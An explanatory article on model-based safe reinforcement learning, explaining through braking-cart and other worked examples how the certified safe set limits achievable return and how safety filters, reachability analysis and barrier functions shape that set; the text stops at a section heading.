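# Why safe-set size limits the performance of model-based safe reinforcement learning, and how a larger safe set can be obtained

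## Constraints, models and the set of states that can be kept safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. The state describes the surroundings fully enough to predict what may come next. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of the rewards it collects. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. For a warehouse robot, the state might include its position and speed, the actions might be motor commands, and the reward might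 rise with each parcel delivered and fall with the electricity used.

Some of these methods use a model, which predicts the next state from the present state and the action. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) calls a method model-based if it uses full, partial or approximate knowledge of the system, and model-free if it relies on experience alone. The model can come from physics, from data, or from a physical formula with a learned correction. A model is usually attractive because the agent can practise on predicted experience or look ahead before each action, and so typically needs fewer trials on the real machine, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains. A model also lets an engineer work out where an action leads before the machine takes it. In the same paper's comparison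 of methods, ordinary model-free learning has no safety guarantee of its own.

Model-based safe reinforcement learning uses a model to find a set of states from which it can show that the agent will always be able to satisfy its constraints, and it stops the agent from leaving that set. The set seldom includes every safe state, and the agent cannot operate or gather data in the ones that are left out.

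### A cart and a wall

Take a cart that rolls straight towards a wall. Two numbers describe its state: the distance x to the wall and the speed v. The only constraint is that the cart must not hit the wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most a metres per second in each second. Full braking from speed v takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the cart covers v²/(2a) before it stops. It can therefore avoid the wall exactly when

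v² ≤ 2ax.

With a = 5 m/s² and x = 10 m, the limit is 10 m/s.

Now let the cart be 10 m from the wall and moving towards it at 12 m/s. It won't touch the wall for about another second, but it needs 14.4 m to stop, so even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall at about 6.6 m/s. A controller that checks only whether the current state breaks a constraint won't detect the problem until it is too late to avoid the collision. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives a more extreme example of a robotic vehicle 2 m from a large wall at 100 km/h. To stop in that space, it would have to brake at nearly twenty times the acceleration of gravity. He also points out that the region where a collision is inevitable depends strongly on speed. At very low speeds it is almost the same as the obstacle itself, but it grows with the square of the speed, so checking only for contact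 is adequate only for slow robots.

Checking for constraint violations a few steps ahead keeps a system safe only if the horizon is long enough. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated a car that could brake at 10 m/s² and chose an action every tenth of a second to minimize braking. When its planner checked for collisions only over a short horizon, the car braked too late and crashed, even from starting states where braking earlier would have prevented the crash. With a horizon of ten steps, the set of states from which it could avoid a crash was nearly as large as possible. Ten steps last one second, enough time to slow the car by 10 m/s, so a much faster car would need a longer horizon.

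The braking task is still used as a test, largely because the correct answer is available. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) finds the true boundary of the safe set by simulating full braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds, then compares a learned policy with that boundary.

### The sets and how they nest

In control theory, the failure set is the set of states that must never occur (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, *The Safety Filter*, 2023). The constraint set contains all other states, which break no constraint at this moment. For the cart, it contains every state in which the cart has not hit the wall, at any speed.

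A set of states Ω is control-invariant if some policy π can keep the system inside it forever, meaning that for every state s in Ω, the next state f(s, π(s)) is also in Ω. The maximal safe set, also called the viability kernel, is the largest control-invariant subset of the constraint set under the true dynamics. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that a system can stay inside this set indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time. For the cart, the maximal safe set is the region v² ≤ 2ax.

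The union of all the control-invariant sets that fit inside the constraint set is itself control-invariant, so it is the single largest such set. *Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) notes that any union of control-invariant sets is control-invariant. This holds because each state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and that set's policy keeps the system there.

Smaller control-invariant sets are easy to find. For example, the states in which the cart is at rest, at any distance from the wall, form one. Hsu et al. observe that a robot can always avoid collisions by never moving, but that buyers may return such a robot. They write that finding some safe set is not particularly difficult in most cases, but finding one large enough to be useful is.

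A practical method produces a certified safe set, or simply a safe set, which is a control-invariant part of the constraint set. The method has a proof or a check for this set and confines the agent to it. Conservatism is the exclusion of states or actions that are in fact safe.

The method can only certify what its model supports, and no model is exact. A careful one comes with an error bound, a range within which the designer assumes the true dynamics to lie. So a third set comes between the certified set and the maximal one, namely the largest set that a policy can hold whatever happens within that range. The three nest:

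certified safe set ⊆ largest set safe under the uncertain model ⊆ maximal safe set

The left-hand inclusion holds because a sound method certifies only sets that are safe under its model. The right-hand inclusion holds because a policy that is safe for every outcome in the range is also safe for the actual outcome, provided the range contains it. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) states the underlying result that if a controller can keep the state inside a set under one range of disturbances, the set stays control-invariant when that range shrinks. The union argument also applies here, so the middle set exists.

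Each inclusion can leave out safe states. The gap between the certified set and the middle set comes from computation, since the method has failed to find, or to prove safe, every state its model would allow. The gap between the middle set and the maximal safe set comes from model uncertainty, and more computation cannot close it.

Suppose the cart is again 10 m from the wall, and its brakes deliver 5 m/s² but its designer can guarantee only 4 m/s². The true speed limit is 10 m/s and the limit under the model is 8.9 m/s, so the loss from uncertainty is 1.1 m/s. If the designer then uses a rough formula, v² ≤ 6x, because it is easier to verify, the certified limit falls to 7.7 m/s, and the loss from computation is 1.2 m/s. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s², the error bound is wrong and the right-hand inclusion fails, because at 8.9 m/s the cart needs more than 11 m to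 stop.

The computational loss often starts with the choice of shape. Many methods search only among simple sets such as ellipsoids, because describing and checking them takes little computation. The union of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so there may be no largest invariant set within that family. *Geometric control of algebraic systems* therefore lets the application determine the objective for choosing among candidates.

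The term "safe set" has no settled meaning in the literature. Hsu and colleagues use it for any control-invariant set that avoids failure, and they warn against confusing it with the constraint set. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also distinguishes a "safety constraint set" from a safe set inside it. But Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, call the constraint set itself the "safe set". Kushwaha and Biron use the term both for the states that satisfy the constraints and for the set that a barrier function defines, and they call the maximal set the "largest feasible set". Yang and colleagues, who complain of inconsistent terminology in the field, write "maximum endlessly feasible region". A claim that a method "stays in the safe set" can therefore mean anything from the system not having failed so far to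 a guarantee that it never will.

### Filters, reachability and barrier functions

A safety filter passes the agent's action to the machine if that action keeps the system in the safe set, and otherwise replaces it. Suppose the cart, with its 5 m/s² brakes, is 10 m from the wall at 9.5 m/s and acts every tenth of a second. If the agent proposes to coast, the cart will be 9.05 m away and will need 9.03 m to stop, so the filter allows the action. If the agent proposes to speed up by 5 m/s², the cart will be about 9 m away and will need 10 m to stop, so the filter brakes instead. A perfect filter in the sense of Hsu and colleagues intervenes only when an action would take the system straight out of the maximal safe set. Such filters are unattainable for most real robots. Many practical filters define the safe set only implicitly. They simulate a backup policy from the state to which the proposed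 action would lead, and check that it reaches a small region already known to be safe. The safe set is then all the states that would pass the check, so a poor backup policy makes it small. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) calls conservativeness the key metric for judging a filter, and uses the size of the safe set as its main measure.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the most direct way to compute the largest safe set that a model allows. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, present it as a game between a controller that steers away from failure and an opponent that picks the worst disturbance the error bound permits. Let g(s) be a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is negative in the failure set. The method starts with V(s) = g(s) and works backwards in time. Each pass replaces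 V(s) with the smaller of g(s) and the highest value of V that the controller can guarantee at the next state, whatever the opponent does. When V stops changing, V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have, starting from s, if both sides play perfectly. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the safe set. For the cart with exactly known brakes, V = x − v²/(2a), which is the distance left once it has stopped. However, the standard method stores V on a grid over the state space, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a two-variable cart needs 10,000 values and a six-variable vehicle needs a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous state variables.

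Control barrier functions require less computation, but the safe set they give may not be the largest possible. The designer supplies a function h that is at least zero on a proposed safe set and negative outside it, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. In one common form, the next value of h must be at least (1 − α) times the present value, with α between 0 and 1, so the system can use at most a fraction α of its remaining margin in each step. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference, shows that a valid h makes the set safe. For many systems, the filter can find the permitted action closest to the agent's choice by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. This corrects the action gently, whereas simply switching to the backup would change the controls abruptly. It is hard to find an h for which some available action always meets the condition. The cart's stopping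 distance suggests one, and *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) develops this idea for a wider class of systems with limited force.

A valid barrier function can certify much less than the maximal safe set. In the braking experiments of Yang and colleagues, the function amounted to h = x − kv², where x is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and the designer chooses k. With k = 0.05, the region where h ≥ 0 is exactly the maximal safe set for brakes of 10 m/s², and it allows speeds up to 14.1 m/s at 10 m from the wall. With k = 0.5, the limit at that distance is 4.5 m/s, as if the brakes were ten times weaker. From the same starting state, the car with k = 0.5 slowed down at once, while the car with k = 0.05 held its speed for a while first. The model was exact, so all of the loss came from computation, specifically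 the poor choice of k. In this small example, the right k follows from the stopping distance. For larger systems, Yang and colleagues say, tuning a barrier function to certify the maximal set typically takes guidance from another tool, such as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which again requires heavy computation on a grid.

### A guarantee at every step, or a limit on the average

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, the cost, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget d. If hitting the wall adds 1 to the cost and ends the run, and d = 0.01, then a policy that drives a little too fast and crashes once in a hundred runs still satisfies the constraint.

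Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that such a formulation can permit rare but catastrophic failures. They instead require that the probability of never entering the failure set be exactly 1. The two formulations coincide when every failure has a positive cost and the budget is zero, because the average cost can then stay within the budget only if failures have zero probability. They treat their own problem as this limiting case.

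An intermediate requirement is that the system stay out of the failure set for all time with probability at least 1 − δ. Hsu and colleagues find this reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which may occasionally bump into things, but much less so for a self-driving car, where dangerous events are rare and a statistical test is likely to miss them. Methods that learn their model from data can usually give only this probabilistic guarantee, because an error bound estimated from a finite sample holds only with high probability.

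Hsu and his co-authors argue that a strict guarantee covers only stated conditions, such as a range of weather, terrain or behaviour by others. This seems to answer critics who say that such guarantees promise absolute safety, which nobody can deliver, but it means the guarantee depends on those conditions holding. A proof that a machine can brake safely on a dry floor, for example, does not apply on a wet one. A more practical complaint, which Schoellig and colleagues acknowledge, is that under heavy uncertainty strict constraints can become impossible to meet or so cautious that the machine is of little use. Many engineers then allow small violations with a penalty. A limit on expected cost lets the agent enter any state as long as the average cost stays within the limit. A guarantee at every step instead sets a boundary in the state space, and the agent can follow only policies that stay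 inside it.

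## How the safe set caps the return an agent can reach

Suppose a method has certified a safe set Ω and a filter confines the agent to it. In a state s in Ω, the agent may take an action only if every next state it could lead to is also in Ω. We write A_Ω(s) for the set of permitted actions. The argument that a small safe set limits performance has three steps.

1. The agent can follow only policies that choose from A_Ω(s) in every state they reach.
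2. If one safe set Ω₁ lies inside another, Ω₂, then every action in A_Ω₁(s) is also in A_Ω₂(s), because an action that is sure to lead into Ω₁ is sure to lead into Ω₂. An agent that starts in the smaller set can therefore follow any policy the smaller set permits under the larger one too.
3. The best policy in a collection cannot get worse when more policies join the collection.

Let V_Ω(s) be the highest return that any permitted policy can collect from the starting state s. Then

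V_Ω₁(s) ≤ V_Ω₂(s) for every s in Ω₁.

The larger safe set allows a higher return than the smaller one only if every best policy under the larger set leaves the smaller set at some point. If one of them stayed inside, the agent could follow it under the smaller set and get the same return.

Yun and colleagues prove a related result for safe sets that a backup policy generates. The policies their filter certifies are a subset of all safe policies, so the best certified return is at most the best safe return. The two are equal whenever the certified policies include an optimal safe one. This result doesn't show which of two backup policies allows a higher return, and the nesting argument does so only if one safe set contains the other. A new backup policy might rescue the system from many more states than the old one but fail in a few where the old one succeeded. If the best behaviour passes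 through those few states, the return can fall even though the set has grown in volume.

The argument is also only about the ceiling. An agent may learn slowly, or get stuck, well below the best return its set permits.

### The cart's fastest trip

The cart shows how much return an agent can lose when the safe set is smaller. It now starts at rest, 20 m from the wall, and must come to rest at the wall as soon as possible. The reward is −1 per second with no discounting, so the return is minus the travel time. The motor and the brakes can each change the cart's speed at a rate of a = 5 m/s². The designer certifies only a braking rate of b, so the safe set is v² ≤ 2bx.

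The fastest permitted trip has two parts. The cart accelerates fully until it meets the boundary of the safe set, and then it follows the boundary down to the wall, which means braking at exactly b. If its top speed is p, the first part covers p²/(2a) and the second p²/(2b), and together they must equal the distance L = 20 m. The two parts last p/a and p/b seconds. Eliminating p gives the least time:

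T = √(2L(1/a + 1/b)).

The boundary speed at each distance is proportional to √b, and so is the area of the safe set on a plot of speed against distance. The last column below gives the shortest time for an easier task, in which the cart must stop at a mark 10 m short of the wall.

| Certified braking b | Share of the maximal set's area | Top speed on the way to the wall | Time to the wall | Time to the mark |
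|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 100% | 10.0 m/s | 4.0 s | 2.83 s |
| 3.2 m/s² | 80% | 8.8 m/s | 4.5 s | 2.83 s |
| 1.25 m/s² | 50% | 6.3 m/s | 6.3 s | 2.86 s |

Losing a fifth of the safe set adds half a second to the trip to the wall and no time to the trip to the mark. Losing half of it makes the trip to the wall 58% longer and the trip to the mark about 1% longer.

The two tasks differ because their fastest trips pass through different parts of the safe set. The fastest trip to the wall spends its whole second half on the boundary of the maximal safe set, so any cut at that boundary slows the cart down. The fastest trip to the mark peaks at 7.1 m/s, 15 m from the wall, where the true limit is 12.2 m/s and the limit with b = 3.2 is still 9.8 m/s. This trip remains possible with any certified braking rate above about 1.7 m/s², so the designer could give up some 40% of the set without slowing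 it.

A tiny loss in the wrong place can reduce the return far more. For example, a slow robot that can stop at once might carry parcels between two rooms of 100 m² each, through a doorway that takes up 0.2 m² of floor. If the certified set leaves out the doorway, it loses only a thousandth of its area and is still control-invariant, because the robot can always stand still, but the robot can never deliver a parcel. The size of a set is therefore a poor guide to the return unless one also knows which states the good policies visit.

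### When a larger set comes with a stricter filter

The second step of the argument assumes that the filter's only restriction on the agent is to keep it in the set. With a barrier-function filter, however, the permitted actions also depend on the choice of h and the decay rate α.

A cart with a larger safe set can still have fewer actions to choose from if its filter limits how fast h may fall. Suppose two carts are each 10 m from the wall, moving toward it at 5 m/s, and both would coast if unfiltered. The first cart's filter uses h = x − v²/10, which certifies the maximal safe set for brakes of 5 m/s², with α = 0.05, so h may lose at most 5% of its value in each tenth of a second. The second cart's filter uses h = x − v²/6.4, which certifies the smaller set for b = 3.2, with α = 1, so h only has to stay at or above zero. Coasting for one step would lower the first cart's h from 7.5 to 7.0,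 below the required 7.125, so the filter makes it brake at about 1.2 m/s². The second cart's h would still be 5.6 after the step, so its filter lets it coast.

The first cart starts with h = 20, and since x is never smaller than h, its distance from the wall after n steps is at least 20 × 0.95ⁿ. It needs more than ten seconds to get within 10 cm of the wall, and in theory it never reaches it. The second cart gets there in about 4.5 s.

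The filter of Yun and colleagues has the same dependence. It requires the safety margin to fall no faster than a chosen rate at every point along the backup policy's predicted path, and again at the end of that path. Two backup policies lead to different predicted paths, so they impose different limits on the agent even in states that both certify. If enlarging the set by changing h or the backup policy brings no gain, the decay rate may be the cause, and the extra states may still be useful. Raising α to 1 removes the extra restriction, but the filter then intervenes late and abruptly.

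### With the maximal safe set, filtering costs nothing in the limit

Oh and colleagues prove that hard safety limits during training do not inevitably hurt the final policy. Many researchers have held that they do, which the paper calls a misconception. The proof uses the perfect filter described earlier, which overrides only actions that could take the system out of the maximal safe set.

The theorem needs several conditions. Every training run must start inside the maximal safe set. The dynamics and the rewards must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. A perfect filter must exist, and it too must stay the same throughout. There are also technical conditions on the spaces and functions involved. Three conclusions follow:

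- The system stays in the maximal safe set throughout training, whatever policies the learner tries.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, as long as the algorithm's own requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold there.
- If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered problem, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best return of any safe policy.

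The proof treats the filter as part of the surroundings. Write φ(s, a) for the action that reaches the machine when the agent proposes a. To find the optimal value of a state, one looks for the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. In the filtered problem this is

max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). Every φ(s, a) is a safe action, and every safe action passes through φ unchanged. So as a runs over all the actions, φ(s, a) runs over exactly the safe ones, and the maximum is the same as

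max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

which is the corresponding expression for an agent that knows the safe actions and chooses only among them. Because γ is below 1, repeating this calculation leads to a single solution V, whatever the starting guess. The two problems have the same equation, so they have the same optimal values. Nothing is lost by excluding the states outside the maximal safe set either, since from there no policy can avoid failure with certainty.

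Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, a small car with two driven wheels had to reach a goal among four pillars. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast around a circle. A square wall enclosed each area. The team could not compute a perfect filter for a system with 40 or more observed quantities, so they trained a backup policy in simulation and built two filters from it. One used a learned estimate of how safe the state was. The other simulated the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepted the action if the car nearly stopped. They compared these filters with soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, whose runs ended at a violation, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which keeps expected safety violations within a set limit.

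Over five repetitions per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations, and the lookup filter allowed fewer than either unfiltered method. On the Goal task, both filtered agents matched soft actor-critic, while CPO needed much longer training to catch up with them. On the Circle task, the agent with the simulating filter earned a clearly higher return than all the others. A filter only removes options, so it cannot have raised the highest return an agent could reach. The unfiltered agent must therefore have learned a policy that was worse than the best one available to it. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by preventing many useless crashes during learning.

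These tests show that an imperfect filter can be good enough for two tasks. The team did not compare safe sets of different known sizes, so the tests don't show how the return depends on set size.

The theorem completes the nesting argument. A certified set permits at most the return that the maximal safe set permits, which by the theorem is the best return of any safe policy. So if a certified set lowers the achievable return, it does so because it is smaller than the maximal set. Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive set may keep the agent from high rewards, and they advise training with the most permissive filter available.

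Their proof also applies to smaller sets. Only the end of the proof uses the fact that the set is maximal, to show that the permitted policies are exactly the safe ones. For any other control-invariant set, with a filter that restricts nothing else, the same steps show that the learner can approach the best return that the set permits. For the cart with b = 3.2, that is a trip of 4.5 s, so the cart cannot achieve the 4.0 s trip however long it trains.

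### Losses that a larger set would not cure

An agent behind a filter can perform badly for reasons that have little to do with the size of its safe set. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies of chattering, in which a policy that doesn't account for the filter repeatedly proposes unsafe actions and the filter overrides them. For example, if a robot's goal lies behind a pillar, the policy steers straight for the goal, the filter turns the robot away from the pillar, and the policy turns it back. A larger safe set would let the robot get closer to the pillar before it started swerving. Training with the filter on is a better remedy, because the agent then experiences the swerving as part of its environment and can learn to drive around the pillar.

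Yun and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a vertical loop that rose above a 3 m ceiling it was not allowed to cross. When they added the filter only after training, the quadrotor never crossed the ceiling, but it tracked the loop 41–45% worse than one trained with the filter. Both used the same backup policy and safe set, so set size cannot explain the difference.

The way a filter replaces actions can also reduce the return. Many filters use projection, replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that the closest safe action is not always the best one. Suppose two motors should together push with a force of 3, and the policy asks for 2 from the first and 1 from the second. If safety limits the first motor to 1, projection cuts it to 1 and leaves the second at 1,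 so the total is only 2. Raising the second motor to 2 would bring the total back to 3. That action is already in the safe set, so the agent doesn't need a larger set to avoid this loss.

Q-learning estimates the long-run value of every action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Gros and colleagues propose restricting this choice to safe actions, instead of picking the best action overall and then projecting it to a safe one. If the estimates are correct for all safe actions, this gives the optimal safe policy. It also avoids relying on the estimates for unsafe actions, which may be badly wrong because the agent never tries them.

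Policy gradient methods need a different correction. They adjust the policy directly, in the direction that seems to raise the return. But when the filter projects a proposed action onto a flat boundary, moving the proposal slightly further out or closer in doesn't change what the machine does. Gros and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix M. For flat boundaries, M = NNᵀ, where the columns of N are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that point along the boundary, so multiplying by M removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary. For policies that pick actions at random, they combine the probability of the action the policy drew with the value of the action the machine carried out. Both corrections make the estimated gradient right on average.

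The learner can get stuck even when its gradient is correct. Suppose the cart's policy proposes accelerating at 5 m/s², the filter changes this to braking at 1 m/s², and the best action is braking at 3 m/s². If the policy proposes accelerating at 4 m/s² instead, the filter still makes the cart brake at 1 m/s² and the return stays the same, so the learner has no indication of which way to change its proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing.

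Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of setting up the learning problem. In one, the filter is part of the environment, as it is for Oh and colleagues. In the other, it is the last layer of the policy, and the learner calculates how the filter's output changes with its input. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal values are the same in both, so the choice does not affect the highest return the agent can reach. It does affect how aliasing, where different proposals lead to the same action, harms the learner. When the filter is part of the environment, the learned value function should be constant across those proposals, but an imperfect estimate often keeps some slope, which can help. When the filter is part of the policy, the gradient across those proposals is exactly zero.

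The team tested both set-ups on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's energy system. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy always gives the same action in the same state, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Some runs with the filter inside the policy never converged. With A2C, which samples its actions at random, the two set-ups produced identical updates, as the theory predicts.

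A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the proposed action and the safe one, which encourages the learner to propose actions closer to the safe ones. For filters inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues developed a version that learns the long-run penalty separately. With TD3, both this version and an older one that adds the penalty directly to each update improved the results on all four tasks. With the better of the two, filtering inside the policy did at least as well as the other set-up with a penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

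Penalties can also do harm. On the obstacle task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, every remedy slightly lowered A2C's return. A policy that samples its actions randomly will often overshoot when it aims near the limit, so a penalty probably keeps it further from the limit than safety requires. The agent would then behave as if its safe set were too small.

Projection is simplest when the safe actions form a convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. When the true safe set is not convex, engineers often use a convex set that fits inside it. This excludes some safe actions, and changing the learning algorithm cannot make them available to the agent.

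### More safe actions, yet a lower return

One experiment seems at first to contradict the nesting argument. It comes from Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method keeps mobile robots away from obstacles and needs no equations of motion, only a simulator that predicts the next state. It relies on a formula called the safety index. In its simplest form, the index is

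I = σ + d_min − d + kw,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, w is the speed at which the robot approaches, σ is a small margin, and k is a number the designer chooses. The method keeps I at or below zero. If I is already above zero, the method looks for an action that brings it down.

Zhao and colleagues picked a state where the index I was above zero and mapped which actions would lower it. With an index based on distance alone, no action did, but more did as they increased k. They then trained agents with different values of k to reach a goal among four hazards. Raising k, which had increased the number of safe actions in the first test, reduced the return.

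The two tests concern different sets. The first counts the actions that help a robot recover from one state outside the safe set, while the return depends mainly on the states inside, where the robot spends its time. Take a robot that approaches an obstacle at w = 1 m/s, with d_min = 0.15 m and a negligible σ. To be in the safe set, it must be at least d_min + kw away, which is 0.65 m for k = 0.5 and 1.15 m for k = 1. To bring the index down from above zero, it must brake harder than w/k, which is 2 m/s² for k = 0.5 and 1 m/s² for k = 1. A larger k therefore makes recovery easier, because gentler braking is enough, but it also shrinks the safe set for any robot heading towards an obstacle. The tests used squared distances, but k has the same effects there.

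On this reading, the result fits the nesting argument. Inside the safe set, the method permits every action that keeps I at or below zero and imposes no decay rate, so it avoids the complication with barrier functions. The safe sets are not quite nested, because a larger k admits a few extra states in which the robot is close to an obstacle but moving away, but these states are unlikely to matter much for reaching a goal. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the lower return to more conservative control, although they did not measure the size of the safe set for each k.

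In their wider results, it is hard to separate the return lost to a small safe set from the return lost to the constraint itself. Across eight combinations of tasks and obstacles, their agent had no violations, and its return ranged from 8% above that of an agent trained without constraints to 27% below it. The largest loss was on a task in which the robot had to push a box to a goal among four large hazards. Two methods that use no safe set, and that did break the constraints, lost 24% and 28% on the same task. Much of the loss there probably came from having to avoid the hazards, which a larger safe set would not change.

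Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best k is the smallest one that leaves the robot at least one safe action in every state. In the simplest form of the index, and with a controller that reacts instantly, this k equals the top speed divided by the maximum deceleration. For a cart with a top speed of 10 m/s and a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², k is 2, and the cart may travel at 5 m/s when it is 10 m from the wall, half the highest speed from which it could still stop in time. A smaller k would permit higher speeds, but a cart at top speed on the boundary of the safe set could not brake hard enough to stay inside, so the set would no longer be control-invariant.

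## What an agent confined to a safe set can and cannot learn

The cap on return applies even to an agent that knows its surroundings perfectly. An agent that is still learning is also limited to data from inside its safe set, which can grow only if those data show that more states are safe. If the data contain no information about states outside the set, the set and the cap stay the same.

### Why learning needs a safe starting point

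An agent that knows nothing about the dynamics cannot take a step that is sure to be safe. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, explain this for one of the simplest control problems. A control u moves a position x along a line according to

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·u_t + w_t,

where w is random noise, and the agent must keep the expected next position, ax + bu, between two limits. If a and b could be any numbers at all, then once the noise has pushed x away from zero, every choice of u breaks a limit for some pair (a, b).

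Rough knowledge of a and b may not be enough either. Suppose the limits are −1 and 1, the position is 0.5, and the agent knows only that a lies between 1 and 3 and b between 0.5 and 1.5. The control u = −1 is safe because it keeps the expected next position within the limits for every allowed a and b. No other control is safe, since u = −0.9 could lead to 1.05 and u = −1.1 to −1.15. At position 0.6, no control is sure to be safe.

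Schiffer and Janson therefore give their algorithm a range for a and b, and a controller known to keep the system inside the limits with a small margin. They argue that this is only slightly stronger than assuming that the problem has a solution. Other methods start from a similar assumption. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes it as crucial and suggests obtaining the first safe policies from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

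### How far a measurement reaches

To certify a state as safe before visiting it, the agent has to extrapolate from states it has already visited. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that knows its own dynamics but not where the hazards are. The constraint holds wherever an unknown function q(x) is at least zero, and the robot takes noisy readings of q. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error range at every point, turns these readings into lower and upper bounds on q. The pessimistic set contains the states whose lower bound is at least zero, and the optimistic set contains the states whose upper bound is at least zero. With high probability, the true constraint set lies between the two. The robot moves only within the pessimistic set.

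This works only if q is regular, meaning it can't change too abruptly from place to place. In the simplest version, q changes by at most 1 per metre. A reading of q = 2 then proves that everything within 2 m is safe, but it can't show whether a spot 10 m away is safe, however many times the robot repeats it.

Inside the set, learning does come to an end. Suppose the robot keeps taking readings at certified points where the error range is still at least ε wide. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it runs out of such points after at most n* readings, where n* is the largest n that satisfies

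n / (β_n γ_n) ≤ C/ε².

Here β_n sets the width of the error ranges, γ_n is the most information that n readings can give about q, and C depends only on the noise. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side, so the bound on the number of readings grows at least fourfold. The robot can therefore learn its own set to any desired accuracy and still know nothing about a region further away.

How much a measurement in one state helps predict what happens in others depends on the model. If the cart's brakes have an unknown strength that is the same at every speed, one hard stop at 2 m/s is enough to predict the stopping distance at 10 m/s. If the brakes fade at high speed, the slow stop is much less informative, and the cart has to brake from gradually higher speeds.

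### When the search for reward stops the expansion

In this example, a polishing machine can run at any speed from 2 to 8. Its owner knows that speed 3 is safe and that changing the speed by one unit changes the reward per run by at most 2 and the safety margin by at most 1. Measurements are exact. The table gives the true values at the relevant speeds.

| Speed | Reward per run | Safety margin | Highest speed this margin certifies |
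|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 (the maximum) |

An agent that maximizes only reward tries speeds 3, 2 and 4. These three runs certify every speed up to 5 and prove that no certified speed can earn more than speed 3. For instance, the reward at speed 4 is 3, so the reward at speed 5 can be at most 5. The agent settles on speed 3 and earns 496 over 100 runs. A second agent makes the same three runs, then one at speed 5 and one at 6.5, which certify speed 8. The two extra runs earn 2 less in total than two runs at speed 3 would, but each later run earns 3 more, so the second agent earns 779 over 100 runs.

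The reward-seeking agent has judged the speeds open to it correctly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that is optimistic about untried options would eventually try speed 8, because the reward there could be as high as 11. Here it is not allowed to try speed 8 until it has used runs on speeds it knows are no better than its current one. As and colleagues call this conflict the exploration–expansion dilemma.

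SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a policy's parameters by experiment, deals with the conflict by keeping two lists of safe settings (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021, *GoSafe*). One contains settings that might be the best, and the other contains settings whose measurement might enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt tests the most uncertain setting on either list. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) combines two similar goals and considers what each would do by itself. The reward-seeking part expands the safe set only while the best setting might plausibly lie near the boundary. After that it stays inside for many iterations, which effectively stops the expansion even if the true safe optimum is still outside. The expansion part instead keeps testing near the boundary until the set can grow no further, then measures the boundary more precisely than necessary before it turns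 to the interior.

Expanding the safe set can also be wasteful. If speed 8 had given a reward of only 4, the second agent would have lost a little and gained nothing, and neither agent could have known this beforehand. Some methods therefore expand only towards a setting that looks promising. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes GoOSE as one such method.

### Safe regions that stay undiscovered

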